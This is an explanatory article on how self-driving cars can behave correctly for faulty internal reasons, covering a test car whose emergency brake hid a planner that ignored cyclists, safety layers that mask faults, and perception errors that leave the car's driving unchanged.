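# Right for the wrong reason in autonomous driving: how correct behaviour hides internal faults and how explanations reveal them

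## How a self-driving car decides, and what "right for the wrong reason" means

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes using data from sensors and usually a detailed map. People tend to judge these cars by their behaviour, such as whether the car stopped, whether it hit anything and how smoothly it drove.

That misses one kind of fault, in which a car does the right thing for a reason that will not hold next time. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a test car that reliably stopped for a cyclist, but only because of an emergency brake. Its planner, the software that chooses the path, took no account of cyclists.

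### One braking decision

Any driver has to work out where they are, what is around them, what will happen next and what to do. The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) used those four questions to introduce its system, and they correspond fairly well to the parts of most self-driving software.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a delivery van has stopped in its lane 30 metres ahead. The car first detects the van with its sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type of sensor adds. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures the 3D shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. Here, lidar detects a large flat surface 30 metres away, the cameras show the van's back doors, and radar measures a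 speed of zero.

The perception module turns this raw data into a list of objects and their positions. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from the robotaxi company Motional whose planner receives each road user as a type (car, cyclist, pedestrian), a box with a direction, and a speed. A map adds lanes, crossings and speed limits. The planner gets no pictures, so it cannot plan around the van if the van is missing from the list.

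The car then predicts where everything will be over the next few seconds. Zoox (2026), another robotaxi company, lists prediction as a separate function, alongside localisation (finding the car's position), perception, planning and control. Phan-Minh and colleagues made predictions inside the planner, using simple assumptions such as pedestrians continuing to walk at a constant speed.

The planner then chooses a path and a speed. The version that Phan-Minh and colleagues built usually generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, ranging from a hard brake of 5 m/s² to a moderate acceleration. It discards those that fail a safety check and scores the rest. If the car held 10 m/s, it would hit the van in three seconds. Braking at a steady 2 m/s² would stop it after 25 metres, five metres short of the van, so a path like that should score well. The controller converts the chosen path into steering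 and brake commands, and the cycle starts again with new sensor data.

A backup brake operates outside this chain. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes a robotaxi whose automatic emergency braking runs alongside the main software, with its own sensing and control hardware. If the planner picks a path into the van, a backup brake overrides the plan, but it activates only when a collision is imminent. Braking hard at 5 m/s², and ignoring delays, a car travelling at 10 m/s stops within 10 metres. At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres, so it could not stop in time for a van 30 metres away.

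Other companies check the plan before the car follows it. Zoox has an extra collision check that evaluates the planned trajectory and can intervene. This check runs its own perception; if it relied on the planner's object list, it would miss any object missing from that list. Waymo has a separate layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

These layers are meant to make the car safer, but they also allow masking, where one part's correct action or a generous safety margin keeps another part's fault from affecting the outcome.

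### Planners written as rules and planners learned from people

Engineers traditionally wrote planners by hand. One classic example, the intelligent driver model, computes the car's acceleration with a formula that uses its speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and how fast that gap is closing. If the car brakes, an engineer can put the numbers into the formula and see why. But hand-written planners are hard to extend. Phan-Minh and colleagues complain that tuning a scoring function by hand is painstaking, and that a fix for one situation often makes another worse.

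Their alternative was to learn the scoring from more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the human driver is maximising some unknown reward and tries to recover it. A neural network gives each candidate trajectory τ a reward r(τ), and the model's probability that the human would pick trajectory τ* is

P(τ*) = exp r(τ*) / Σ exp r(τ)

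where the sum runs over all the candidates. Training adjusts the network so that the path the human really drove becomes more probable. With two candidates, braking at a reward of 2 and carrying on at a reward of 0, braking gets a probability of about 88%. The planner that Kenny and colleagues put on the test track is a modified version of this design. They trained it on 80 hours of human driving, and it picks the highest-scoring of 146 candidates.

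The formula does not include the human's reason for braking. The human braked for the van, but traffic in the next lane may have slowed too, and a network that scores paths by the next lane would then do equally well on that example. A shortcut is a cue, like the slowing traffic, that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. An engineer cannot find a shortcut by reading the network as they could read a formula. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) puts readable guardrails around learned planners because this opacity makes their failures hard to predict.

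In practice the two approaches mix. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional search to find a set of safe trajectories and a learned score to select the most human-like one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training can adjust every stage at once, from sensors to path. The model still outputs descriptions of objects and road layout along the way, which helps a separate onboard layer check its trajectories. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering produces no such descriptions to inspect.

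Whatever its design, a planner has to pass tests before it goes on the road. An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded scene and measures how far its path is from the one the human drove, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves a simulated car, and the next scene depends on where the car ended up. The difference matters a good deal for planners that imitate people, because small errors carry the car into situations absent from the planner's training data, where the errors grow. An open-loop test never shows this drift because it restarts from the human's position at every step.

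Researchers use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" differently. Phan-Minh and colleagues used "closed-loop" for a replay in which their car followed its own plan for ten seconds while the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. If the car brakes earlier than the human did, a vehicle that cannot react can hit it from behind, so they treat their safety score as a lower bound. Waymo calls this kind of replay "open-loop" and keeps "closed-loop" for simulations in which the other vehicles respond. Under any of these definitions, the test scores the car's driving without checking the reason for it.

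### Outcome against reason

A car is right for the wrong reason when it acts correctly but the process that produced the action is faulty and would fail in other conditions the car is meant to handle. Combining a right or wrong outcome with a right or wrong internal reason gives four cases.

| | Sound internal reason | Faulty internal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | The car stops behind a van because perception lists the van and the planner gives paths through it a low score. | The car stops for a cyclist whom its planner left out of account, because a backup brake steps in. |
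| Wrong outcome | The car brakes properly for a pedestrian, and an inattentive driver runs into it from behind. | The car halts on a clear road because its planner has registered a stopped vehicle that is not there. |

The phrase "meant to handle" limits the definition to the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive safely, which companies define as its operational design domain. If a car drives only in the desert, the mistakes its planner would make in snow don't count against the planner.

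Outcome-only evaluation scores the car on what it did, so it distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns. It marks down the car that a careless driver hit. It catches the halt on a clear road, because someone in the car will probably complain. But the stop for the cyclist looks exactly like good driving, so nobody has a reason to investigate it.

### Outcome, cause and explanation

The standard example of this problem is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people concluded in 1904 that there was no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and showed in 1907 that Hans was reading the trainer's body language. Questioners tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when it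 came, and the horse stopped tapping. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

The outcome was a correct number of taps, and the cause was the questioner's posture. Von Osten's explanation was that Hans could do sums, and he believed it and never accepted Pfungst's findings. No one could tell from fifty right answers that the explanation was wrong, and von Osten's sincerity made it more convincing.

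The halt on a clear road also shows how an observer can mistake the reason for a car's behaviour. Kenny and colleagues saw their car stop repeatedly next to a traffic cone. The safety driver reasonably blamed the cone, but the car still stopped there after the team took it away. Inside the planner, a unit trained to represent "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the stop. The planner's final step uses only units of this kind, so Kenny and colleagues call these units' values a causally faithful explanation.

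A faithful explanation reports what actually determined the decision. The explanation here described the planner correctly, even though it referred to a vehicle that was not on the road. For someone trying to find the fault, an accurate description of the planner is more useful than an accurate description of the road.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation can make a fault harder to find. In the van example, the planner might really be reacting to slow traffic in the next lane while a dashboard message reads "stopping for van". Because the message matches the view through the windscreen, a passenger or engineer who reads it has less reason to look further than if the screen had been blank.

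Explanations that people generate from outside a finished model carry this risk, because nothing in how they are made ties them to the model's decision. Tomov (2026) similarly points out in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that explanations in ordinary language can be easy to understand but inaccurate. Tomov works at Motional and co-wrote the study with Kenny, and so has a rival method to promote, but the distinction between clarity and accuracy is still valid.

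### Where the fault sits, and when there is none

The fault can be in perception, in planning, or in the link between them. If the perception module places the van two metres too far away, a planner that leaves five metres to spare will still stop in time. The planner that reacts to the next lane has a planning fault. In the cyclist case, Kenny and colleagues found the fault in the link. Perception had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to receive cyclists as input. Testing perception alone would not reveal this kind of fault.

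A car's reason for braking can be unexpected without being faulty. Some systems judge an object's danger from its position relative to the car's path, without classifying it. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability in Automated Driving* that a car can then brake for an object it cannot identify. Braking for a mattress on a motorway is sensible even if the software has no category for mattresses. Rakotonirainy and colleagues object that the car can then give the driver only a poor explanation, which is a separate failing from braking for a bad reason.

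Backups are harder to judge because the same device can work as intended in one car and hide a fault in another. For example, the guardrail that Heim and colleagues built takes a rough path from any planner and reworks it into one that the car can safely follow. In its most cautious setting, it always yields to moving objects that it predicts will cross the path. They tested it with four planners in simulation and with two of those, which were very different in kind, on real cars.

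One was a search-based planner for casino pick-up areas. It ignores moving objects by design and relies on the guardrail to yield to them. The team tested the pair in 413 simulated scenarios and 18 staged ones on a private track before taking them onto the Las Vegas Strip, and the safety driver never had to prevent a collision. The public part of that record covers only about 640 metres of driving, so it is weak evidence of safety. Still, when this car yields to a pedestrian, the guardrail is working as intended, so it is not a fault that the planner ignores moving objects.

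The other was a learned planner called Urban Driver, which is supposed to take moving traffic into account. On the track, with the guardrail set to ignore moving objects, the safety driver had to take over twice because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. There were no such takeovers with the cautious setting. In 1,602 simulated scenarios, the same change cut front collisions from about six per hundred to one per hundred. The car now stopped where it should, even though the planner itself had not improved. Heim and colleagues say their guardrail can mask unsafe behaviour like this, and they suggest looking for it by comparing the path the planner proposed with the path the guardrail produced.

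## The stop for a cyclist that the planner ignored

### What happened on the track

The cyclist case comes from tests on a private track, where Kenny and colleagues ran an experimental planner in a Motional car and watched for behaviour that surprised the driver. Three people rode in the car. The safety driver drove by hand between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each one and took over if the car became unsafe. A support engineer loaded the software and set the destinations, and a researcher directed the testing.

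In the cyclist tests, the driver approached a cyclist manually, then switched to self-driving at whatever speed felt safe, as the team had instructed. The car then had to deal with the cyclist at that speed, so the speed also roughly indicates how far the driver trusted the car.

In the first round the car stopped safely every time. The driver assumed that it had stopped because it detected the cyclist, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. This was reasonable. Perception had detected the cyclist, and a map on the dashboard displayed detected objects, so the driver could presumably see the cyclist on the screen as the car stopped.

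The dashboard also showed percentages for named situations, which came from a layer that Kenny and colleagues had built into the planner. The figure for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout each of these tests. That proved little on its own, because the figure had also been a very poor indicator of cyclists in recorded driving. But it didn't fit with the car repeatedly stopping for a cyclist, and over time the driver noticed the mismatch. In a second round of tests, with a reported sample size of 23, the driver switched to self-driving at lower speeds.

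Later analysis showed why the figure was low. Perception had listed the cyclist among its objects, but the planner's inputs did not include cyclists, so the planner scored its candidate paths as if the cyclist were not there and chose ones that would have ended in a collision. The car continued until a collision was imminent, when the backup brake stopped it. The driver had been right to slow down, but for a reason that the dashboard could not show.

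Kenny and colleagues tested their explanation of the traffic-cone stops by removing the cone. The equivalent test here, switching off the backup brake to see whether the car hit the cyclist, would have been too dangerous, so the diagnosis rests on analysis after the event. Heim and colleagues ran a safe version of this test on another planner in a Motional car. After the learned planner Urban Driver failed to stop for the vehicle ahead and the safety driver took over, they replayed the scene in simulation. The planner's own path ended in a collision, which their guardrail's cautious setting would have prevented.

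This case is one fault in one prototype, so it isn't evidence that robotaxis on the road can't handle cyclists, and it doesn't show how common such faults are. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. When the team took it to public roads in Las Vegas, the safety driver did all the driving and the software only ran in the background. The case is useful because the record is so complete, from the driver's first guess to the eventual diagnosis.

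### Did the car see the cyclist?

The car did see the cyclist. Many readers will have thought it didn't, which is understandable because the people involved have described the fault in four different ways.

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) first described the stop in a preprint that came out almost two years before the *Nature* paper. They blamed a "lack of appropriate input features" and wrote that "built-in rule-based systems" had overruled the planner. In their conclusion, they also guessed that the training data had contained too few scenes with cyclists.

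Those two faults need different repairs. If the planner never receives cyclists as input, extra training scenes with cyclists will not help, because the cyclists will be missing from its input in those scenes too. If it does receive them but was trained on too few, it needs more of those scenes. An engineer who fixed the input would probably have to retrain the planner as well, but the input has to be fixed first.

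The *Nature* paper settles on the missing input as the explanation, and it gives the clearest account of perception, which it says detected the cyclist. But it uses "detect" in two senses. A few lines earlier, Kenny and colleagues write that the low percentage meant their explanation system, CW-Net, "was failing to detect the cyclist". Both statements are true, because the earlier one refers to the concept layer inside the planner and the later one to the perception module.

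MIT News lost that distinction in the university's press release, writing that the explanations revealed a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". Most people think of detecting as something that cameras do, so they will take this to mean that the car's vision failed. The wording is just about defensible if "the model" means the planner. Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026) translated the phrase into Spanish almost word for word.

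In Motional's account, by contrast, Tomov writes that the car was "properly detecting and stopping for the cyclist" while the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. This correctly places the fault in the planner, but "properly" is generous for a stop that depended on an emergency brake.

The accounts also differ on how the team found the fault. MIT News credits the explanations with revealing both the bad configuration and the collision course. In the *Nature* paper, the explanations supplied only a suspiciously low number, and later analysis found the fault. The paper's version is more believable because the number would have been low whether perception had missed the cyclist, the planner had received the cyclist but the concept layer had failed to recognise the situation, or the input had been missing. Somebody had to trace the cyclist through the software to find out which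 had happened.

An engineer who believed the popular version would waste a lot of effort collecting more pictures of cyclists and retraining the perception module. The planner would still choose paths through cyclists, because the improved detections would never reach it.

The popular version also makes the backup seem more capable than the evidence shows. The main perception system had detected the cyclist, so a backup could have stopped the car using the same object list. It would have needed its own working sensors only if the main system had missed the cyclist, as in the popular version. Motional's current robotaxi has an emergency brake with separate sensing, but Kenny and colleagues do not identify the system that stopped their test car.

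Another candidate is Lab2Car, the guardrail that Heim and colleagues built and that Kenny and colleagues used to run their planner on the car. In its more cautious settings, it keeps the car clear of moving objects on the perception system's list. However, Lab2Car reshapes a path several seconds ahead, while the *Nature* paper describes a system that commands the brakes when a collision is imminent, which sounds much more like an emergency brake. The preprint uses the plural "systems", so more than one layer may have been involved.

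### How a backup brake hides a bad plan

A common rule for triggering a backup brake uses time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary cyclist 10 metres away has one second left. While the time is above the trigger value, the backup does nothing and the car follows the planner. Once the time falls below that value, the backup's brake command replaces the planner's command.

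The backup responds in the same way whether a bad plan comes from a missing input, a badly trained network or a programming error. This makes it valuable, since nobody can list every planner fault in advance. But because the response is always the same, it does not show which fault occurred, and a bystander sees only a car stopping for a cyclist.

Companies also use the word "backup" for spare hardware. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes redundant computers and brakes that can stop a Waymo car if the primary system fails. Spare brakes alone don't protect against a bad plan. If the planner picks a path through a cyclist and every component is working, the car will follow that path.

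A backup brake can prevent a collision only up to a certain speed. Suppose the planner ignores a cyclist standing still in the lane. The backup triggers when the time to collision is 1.0 second, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. These are assumed round numbers and do not describe Motional's car.

At speed v, the car has v × 1.0 metres available when the backup triggers. It uses up 0.3v metres before the brakes respond and another v²/(2 × 8) metres while braking. It stops in time if

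0.3v + v²/16 ≤ 1.0v

which rearranges to

v ≤ 2 × 8 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 11.2 m/s

or about 40 km/h.

| Speed when the backup triggers | Distance available | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 5 m | 3.06 m | Stops 1.94 m short |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10 m | 9.25 m | Stops 0.75 m short |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 12 m | 12.6 m | Hits at about 3 m/s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 15 m | 18.56 m | Hits at about 7.5 m/s |
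| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 20 m | 31 m | Hits at about 13 m/s |

The planner has the same fault in every row. A team that ran all its tests at 10 m/s or less would record only safe stops, possibly for months. Above the limit of 11.2 m/s, a car travelling at speed v hits the cyclist at √(v(v − 11.2)). Increasing the car's speed by 3 m/s, from 12 to 15 m/s, increases the impact speed by more than 4 m/s.

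The limit also depends on the road surface and how quickly the brakes respond. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the limit drops to 7 m/s. At 10 m/s, the car that stopped 75 centimetres short of the cyclist in the dry would hit the cyclist at about 5.5 m/s on the wet road. If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.3, the dry-road limit falls to 8 m/s.

The cyclist's movement matters just as much. If the cyclist is riding away from the car at 5 m/s, a car doing 15 m/s closes the gap at only 10 m/s, and the backup can slow it down in time. At the same speed, the car hits a cyclist who has stopped. A cyclist who swerves into the lane 0.6 seconds ahead of the car leaves only 0.3 seconds for braking, so the car can avoid a collision only if it is doing 4.8 m/s (about 17 km/h) or less.

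All of this assumes that the backup detects the cyclist. Volvo Cars' *Collision warning*, part of the manual for an older model, lists the limits of one camera-based system. The system could detect only cyclists directly ahead who were travelling in the same direction as the car. It might detect a cyclist to the left or right late or not at all, and it did not work in darkness or in tunnels, even with street lighting. Newer systems may well do better, but with limits like these, a planner fault could stay hidden through a summer of daytime tests and then appear at a junction or after dark.

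Volvo also warned drivers that the feature was a supplementary aid and no substitute for their attention. Engineers generally design an emergency brake on the assumption that something else normally prevents collisions. Nothing in the test car's planner did this for cyclists, so the emergency brake had become their main protection, with only the safety driver as backup.

### Why not brake earlier?

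An obvious remedy is to trigger the backup sooner. A trigger at 1.5 seconds raises the limit in the example from 11.2 to 19.2 m/s, or about 69 km/h, which would cover most city driving.

Good driving also produces short times to collision. A planner that accounts for the cyclist might brake gently at 2 m/s², aiming to stop two metres away. When the car's speed is v, the remaining gap is 2 + v²/4 metres, so the time to collision is 2/v + v/4 seconds. This reaches a minimum of about 1.4 seconds at 2.8 m/s. A simple trigger at 1.5 seconds would cause emergency braking near the end of this good stop, while one at 1.0 second would not. Real systems can use better rules, such as ones that account for the car already braking, but every rule has to trade late stops against needless ones.

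Needless stops also injure people. BGR reports on injury records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US workplace safety regulator. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Test drivers for Zoox described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. BGR does not link these injuries to backup brakes specifically, so its report shows only the harm from unnecessary hard braking in general. The injuries are a good reason to reserve an emergency brake for emergencies, but doing so leaves faster traffic less protected from a bad plan.

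The same arithmetic helps explain the safety driver's decision to slow down. In the example, going from 15 m/s to 5 m/s turns a collision into a stop with nearly two metres to spare. MIT News suggests that a driver who knew about the fault could slow down or take manual control sooner. But the fault is also harder to notice at lower speeds, because at 5 m/s the car stops about where a good planner would have stopped it. The remaining sign is how abruptly it stops. The backup stops the car in about 0.6 seconds of hard braking, while a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds. A passenger might notice the jolt and still attribute it to cautious driving, and only a record of which component commanded the brakes would show the cause.

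### Layers that check the plan first

A fallback layer checks the planner's path before the car follows it, so it can correct a mistake earlier and more smoothly than a backup brake, which acts at the last moment.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues at Woven Planet, a self-driving division of Toyota, built a safety layer for a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco (*SafetyNet*, 2021). The layer checks whether the car can physically follow each path, given limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (how suddenly the acceleration changes). It also checks whether the path breaks a traffic rule, for example by running a red light or leaving the road surface. Finally, it compares the car's position at each step with the predicted positions of other road users, and checks following distance and time to collision.

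If the path passes, the car follows it unchanged. If it fails, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane, including paths that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these, and the car follows the acceptable path τᵢ that is closest to the planner's original path τ̄, as measured by the distance ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖.

This rule is sensible because it preserves as much as possible of what the planner was trying to do. It is also likely to mask the planner's faults, because the layer replaces a bad path with the most similar path that passes, which makes the car's behaviour look as much as possible like the planner's own driving.

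Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner with and without the layer on 80 hours of recorded driving. In their simulator, other vehicles could brake to avoid the car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
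| Driving well behind the human's pace | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The collision count is strict, since it includes coming within 5 centimetres of a road edge or obstacle. Even so, a 95% drop is very large, and the main drawback was more timid driving. Over more than 150 miles on the road in San Francisco with safety drivers, the layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

Vitelli and colleagues also trained planners on 5, 50 and 150 hours of driving. Without the layer, the planners with the least training drove erratically, and some left the route or never moved at all. With the layer switched on, collisions were close to zero however little training the planner had. They rightly present this as an advantage, because a team can safely put an immature planner on the road and learn from it. But it also means that the team can hardly tell a good planner from a poor one by the complete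 car's collision count.

The layer did help them find faults when they reviewed its interventions by hand. The planner took corners too tightly. It treated all vehicles as about the same size, which is a problem next to a bus. Near traffic lights it sometimes failed to give way to oncoming traffic, and they traced this to artificial disturbances they had added to the training data.

The layer did not prevent some failures. In one simulated case, an acceptable path had taken the car close to the centre line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the layer could no longer keep a comfortable distance between them. It did not check how close the car came to the lane boundary. Every fallback has this weakness to some extent, because it has to start from wherever the planner has taken the car.

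A layer like this would probably have caught the path through the cyclist if its engineers had given it the full list of road users from perception. It could have slowed the car earlier and more gently than an emergency brake. The ride would have been safer, but the driver would have had even less reason to suspect the planner.

The guardrail that Heim and colleagues built reworks every path, good or bad, and can make driving slower and less comfortable. In 30-second simulated drives with Urban Driver, the most cautious setting cut the average distance travelled from 214 metres to 112 and raised breaches of the comfort limit on acceleration and braking from about 0.2 per drive to about 0.8. A less strict setting lets the car go ahead of another road user when the planner's timing leaves room. With that setting, the car was just as safe in these tests and travelled 136 metres on average. No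 setting eliminated collisions, because the guardrail relies on predictions of what other road users will do, and those are sometimes wrong.

The safety check can also come before the learned choice, as it does in the planner that Tomov and colleagues drove for more than 500 miles around Las Vegas. This leaves fewer unsafe choices for an emergency brake to correct. Faults can still be masked, because a learned component with poor preferences will appear sound if every option it receives is safe. The search that supplies the options also has to take cyclists into account to rule out paths that would endanger them.

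### The case for layers

The backups are still worth having. On the test track, the planner's path led into a cyclist, and the backup repeatedly brought the car to a safe stop. As Vitelli and colleagues argue, rules for all of driving are enormously difficult to write, but a rule that rejects a path through a solid object is much easier, so it makes sense to let the learned planner drive and have simple rules check it.

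A backup also makes collisions rarer, because the two failure rates multiply if the failures are independent. For example, if a planner mishandles one cyclist in 100 and the backup fails in one of every 100 cases where the car needs it, the car hits one cyclist in 10,000, a lower rate than either part could achieve alone.

Now suppose someone leaves cyclists out of the planner's inputs. The planner mishandles all of them, and the car hits one in 100. The car is now a hundred times more dangerous, but there is still a 79% chance of no collision in a run of 23 tests (0.99²³ ≈ 0.79). The team would need about 69 tests to have an even chance of seeing a collision. The true figures could be worse, because darkness or heavy rain can make the planner and the backup fail together, in which case their failures are no longer independent.

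So the case for layers is sound as long as each layer works. Designers intend a backup to catch occasional planner errors, but if it has to catch the same error every time, the car has one less layer of protection against that error.

To account for this, Heim and colleagues propose using a guardrail like training wheels. A new planner starts in the most cautious setting, and the team loosens the guardrail in stages as the planner improves, until the car just follows the planner's path. A planner that depends on the guardrail should start to fail at some stage, ideally in simulation or on a track. Urban Driver never reached public roads, partly because it repeatedly got stuck producing stationary paths after it stopped.

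## Perception errors that leave the outcome unchanged

In the cyclist case, perception worked and the planner was at fault. A car can also behave correctly when its perception module makes an error. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) calls these errors safe mis-detections. Whether an error is safe depends not only on the error but also on factors such as the car's speed, the distance to the object and how the rest of the software handles an incorrect list of detected objects.

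### The wrong label

If a van is standing in the lane, the car needs to know where the van is and that it isn't moving. Perception could label it a bus or a shipping container and the car would brake at the same point. Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo (2024), in *Savvy*, propose using this deliberately. Their design would identify an elephant as an obstacle in time to stop, rather than as an elephant too late. They have not yet tested the design, but the reasoning is sound for objects that stay still.

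The label matters more when an object can move, because the software uses it to predict where the object will go. If the software labels a pedestrian at the kerb as a post, it will not predict that the pedestrian may step into the road, but the car still drives correctly as long as the pedestrian stands still.

### Missed frames

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out how often a detector can miss a stopped car before the misses become dangerous. In their example, a self-driving car approaches the stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and its lidar detector processes 10 frames a second. A tracker links each object's detections over time and drops an object only after nine misses in a row. During shorter gaps, the stopped car stays on the planner's list of objects and the self-driving car keeps braking.

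Normally the car brakes at 2.01 m/s² and stops four metres short. If the tracker drops the stopped car, the braking stops too, and the car may even speed up. When the detector finds the stopped car again, the self-driving car can brake at up to 2.86 m/s². The interruption is hazardous if at any point

x < v² / (2 × 2.86)

where x is the distance left and v is the speed. The right-hand side is the shortest distance in which the car can stop.

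Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the shortest hazardous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car, and the self-driving car accelerates at 3.02 m/s² during it. Their braking rates imply that the self-driving car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s when the interruption begins and could stop in 11 metres. When the interruption ends, it is travelling at 9.4 m/s and needs nearly all of the remaining 15.5 metres to stop. At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. Adding the nine misses that make the tracker drop the stopped car gives a minimum of 14 missed frames.

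Fourteen misses in a row leave half a second without braking, and the result depends on the distance. The table applies the formula to this case, on the assumption that the car accelerates during the gap but stays within the speed limit.

| Distance when the tracker drops the stopped car | Speed | Distance left after the gap | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10.2 m/s | 24.6 m | 21.6 m | Stops with 3 m to spare |
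| 20 m | 8.0 m/s | 15.6 m | 15.9 m | Hits at about 1.2 m/s |
| 8 m | 4.0 m/s | 5.6 m | 5.3 m | Stops with 0.3 m to spare |

The misses are dangerous between these two distances, because the car has room to recover at 30 metres and is already slow at 8 metres. With a longer gap of 19 misses in a row, the car at 30 metres also crashes, at almost 4 m/s. With better brakes that slow it at 8 m/s², the rate assumed earlier for the backup brake, the car in the middle row would need less than six metres to stop, and nobody would notice the misses.

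The order of the misses also matters. Eighteen misses split into two separate runs of nine are harmless in this system because the detector finds the stopped car again after each run. This depends on the tracker restoring the car quickly. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) used software that passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames, which would lengthen the time the planner is without the car.

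In tests on recorded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. Salay and colleagues treated the misses as independent and calculated that the chance of 14 or more misses during one approach was at most about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. The limit for crowded scenes is higher mainly because they had only 67 crowded frames to test, which left a wide margin of error.

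They acknowledge that the weak point is the assumption that misses are independent of one another. A detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it, so a test fleet could record thousands of scattered, harmless misses before encountering a vehicle that the detector misses many times in a row.

### False objects and real reasons to stop

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, found a recorded scene in which a detector reported several pedestrians who did not exist. The false pedestrians made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. By contrast, Kenny and colleagues' planner registered a stopped vehicle beside a traffic cone, which drew attention because there was no good reason to stop.

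A correct stop is weak evidence of good detection if the car also stops when nothing is there. Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles*, programmed four imaginary cars for a cycling simulator. The "conservative" and "perfect" cars both stopped for all eight pedestrians at crossings, but the conservative car also stopped at six of the eight empty crossings, while the perfect car stopped at none of them. Both cars would score perfectly on a test with a pedestrian at every crossing.

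These behaviours are scripted, so they are not evidence of how often real cars stop without cause, but they show why a manufacturer might accept some needless stops. A third, "liberal" car had sensors as good as the conservative car's but a higher threshold for braking. It never stopped at an empty crossing, but it drove past six of the eight pedestrians.

Other traffic can also lead a car to act correctly despite a perception error. A self-driving car that misreads a red light as green still stops if there is a queue in front of it, so the error has no effect until the car is first in line. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of rules that can infer a red light from a stopped vehicle in front and use that inference to correct the misreading.

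### Errors that cancel

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is catching up with a cyclist 18 metres ahead, riding at 4 m/s. To match the cyclist's speed just in time, the car has to brake at (10 − 4)² / (2 × 18) = 1 m/s². The perception system overestimates the distance as 24.5 metres and underestimates the cyclist's speed as 3 m/s. The planner then calculates the braking as (10 − 3)² / (2 × 24.5), which is also 1 m/s².

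If an engineer corrects the speed estimate but not the distance estimate, the planned deceleration falls to 0.73 m/s² and the car brakes too gently, so improving perception has made the driving worse. The errors also stop cancelling when the scene changes. If the cyclist has stopped, the car needs to brake at 2.8 m/s², but with the same two errors the planner computes 2.5 m/s².

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, provide a more general way to analyse this. They treat the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility (EU), given where perception places everything. The choice between the right action a* and an alternative a depends on the preference score

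ξ = EU(a*) − EU(a)

and a perception error affects that choice only by changing ξ.

In the paper's example, a car two metres wide drives down the middle of a road six metres wide. Hitting a cone has a cost of 10 and stopping hard has a cost of 5. The cone is actually two to three metres left of centre, so carrying on has no cost, and ξ, the cost of stopping minus the cost of carrying on, is +5. If perception places the cone within a metre of the centre, carrying on has a cost of 10, so ξ is −5 and the car stops needlessly. Placing the cone two to three metres right of centre would be a bigger error, five metres instead of two, but ξ would stay at +5 and the car would carry on. Some errors raise ξ, and these can offset others that lower it.

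### Missed detections in Baidu's Apollo

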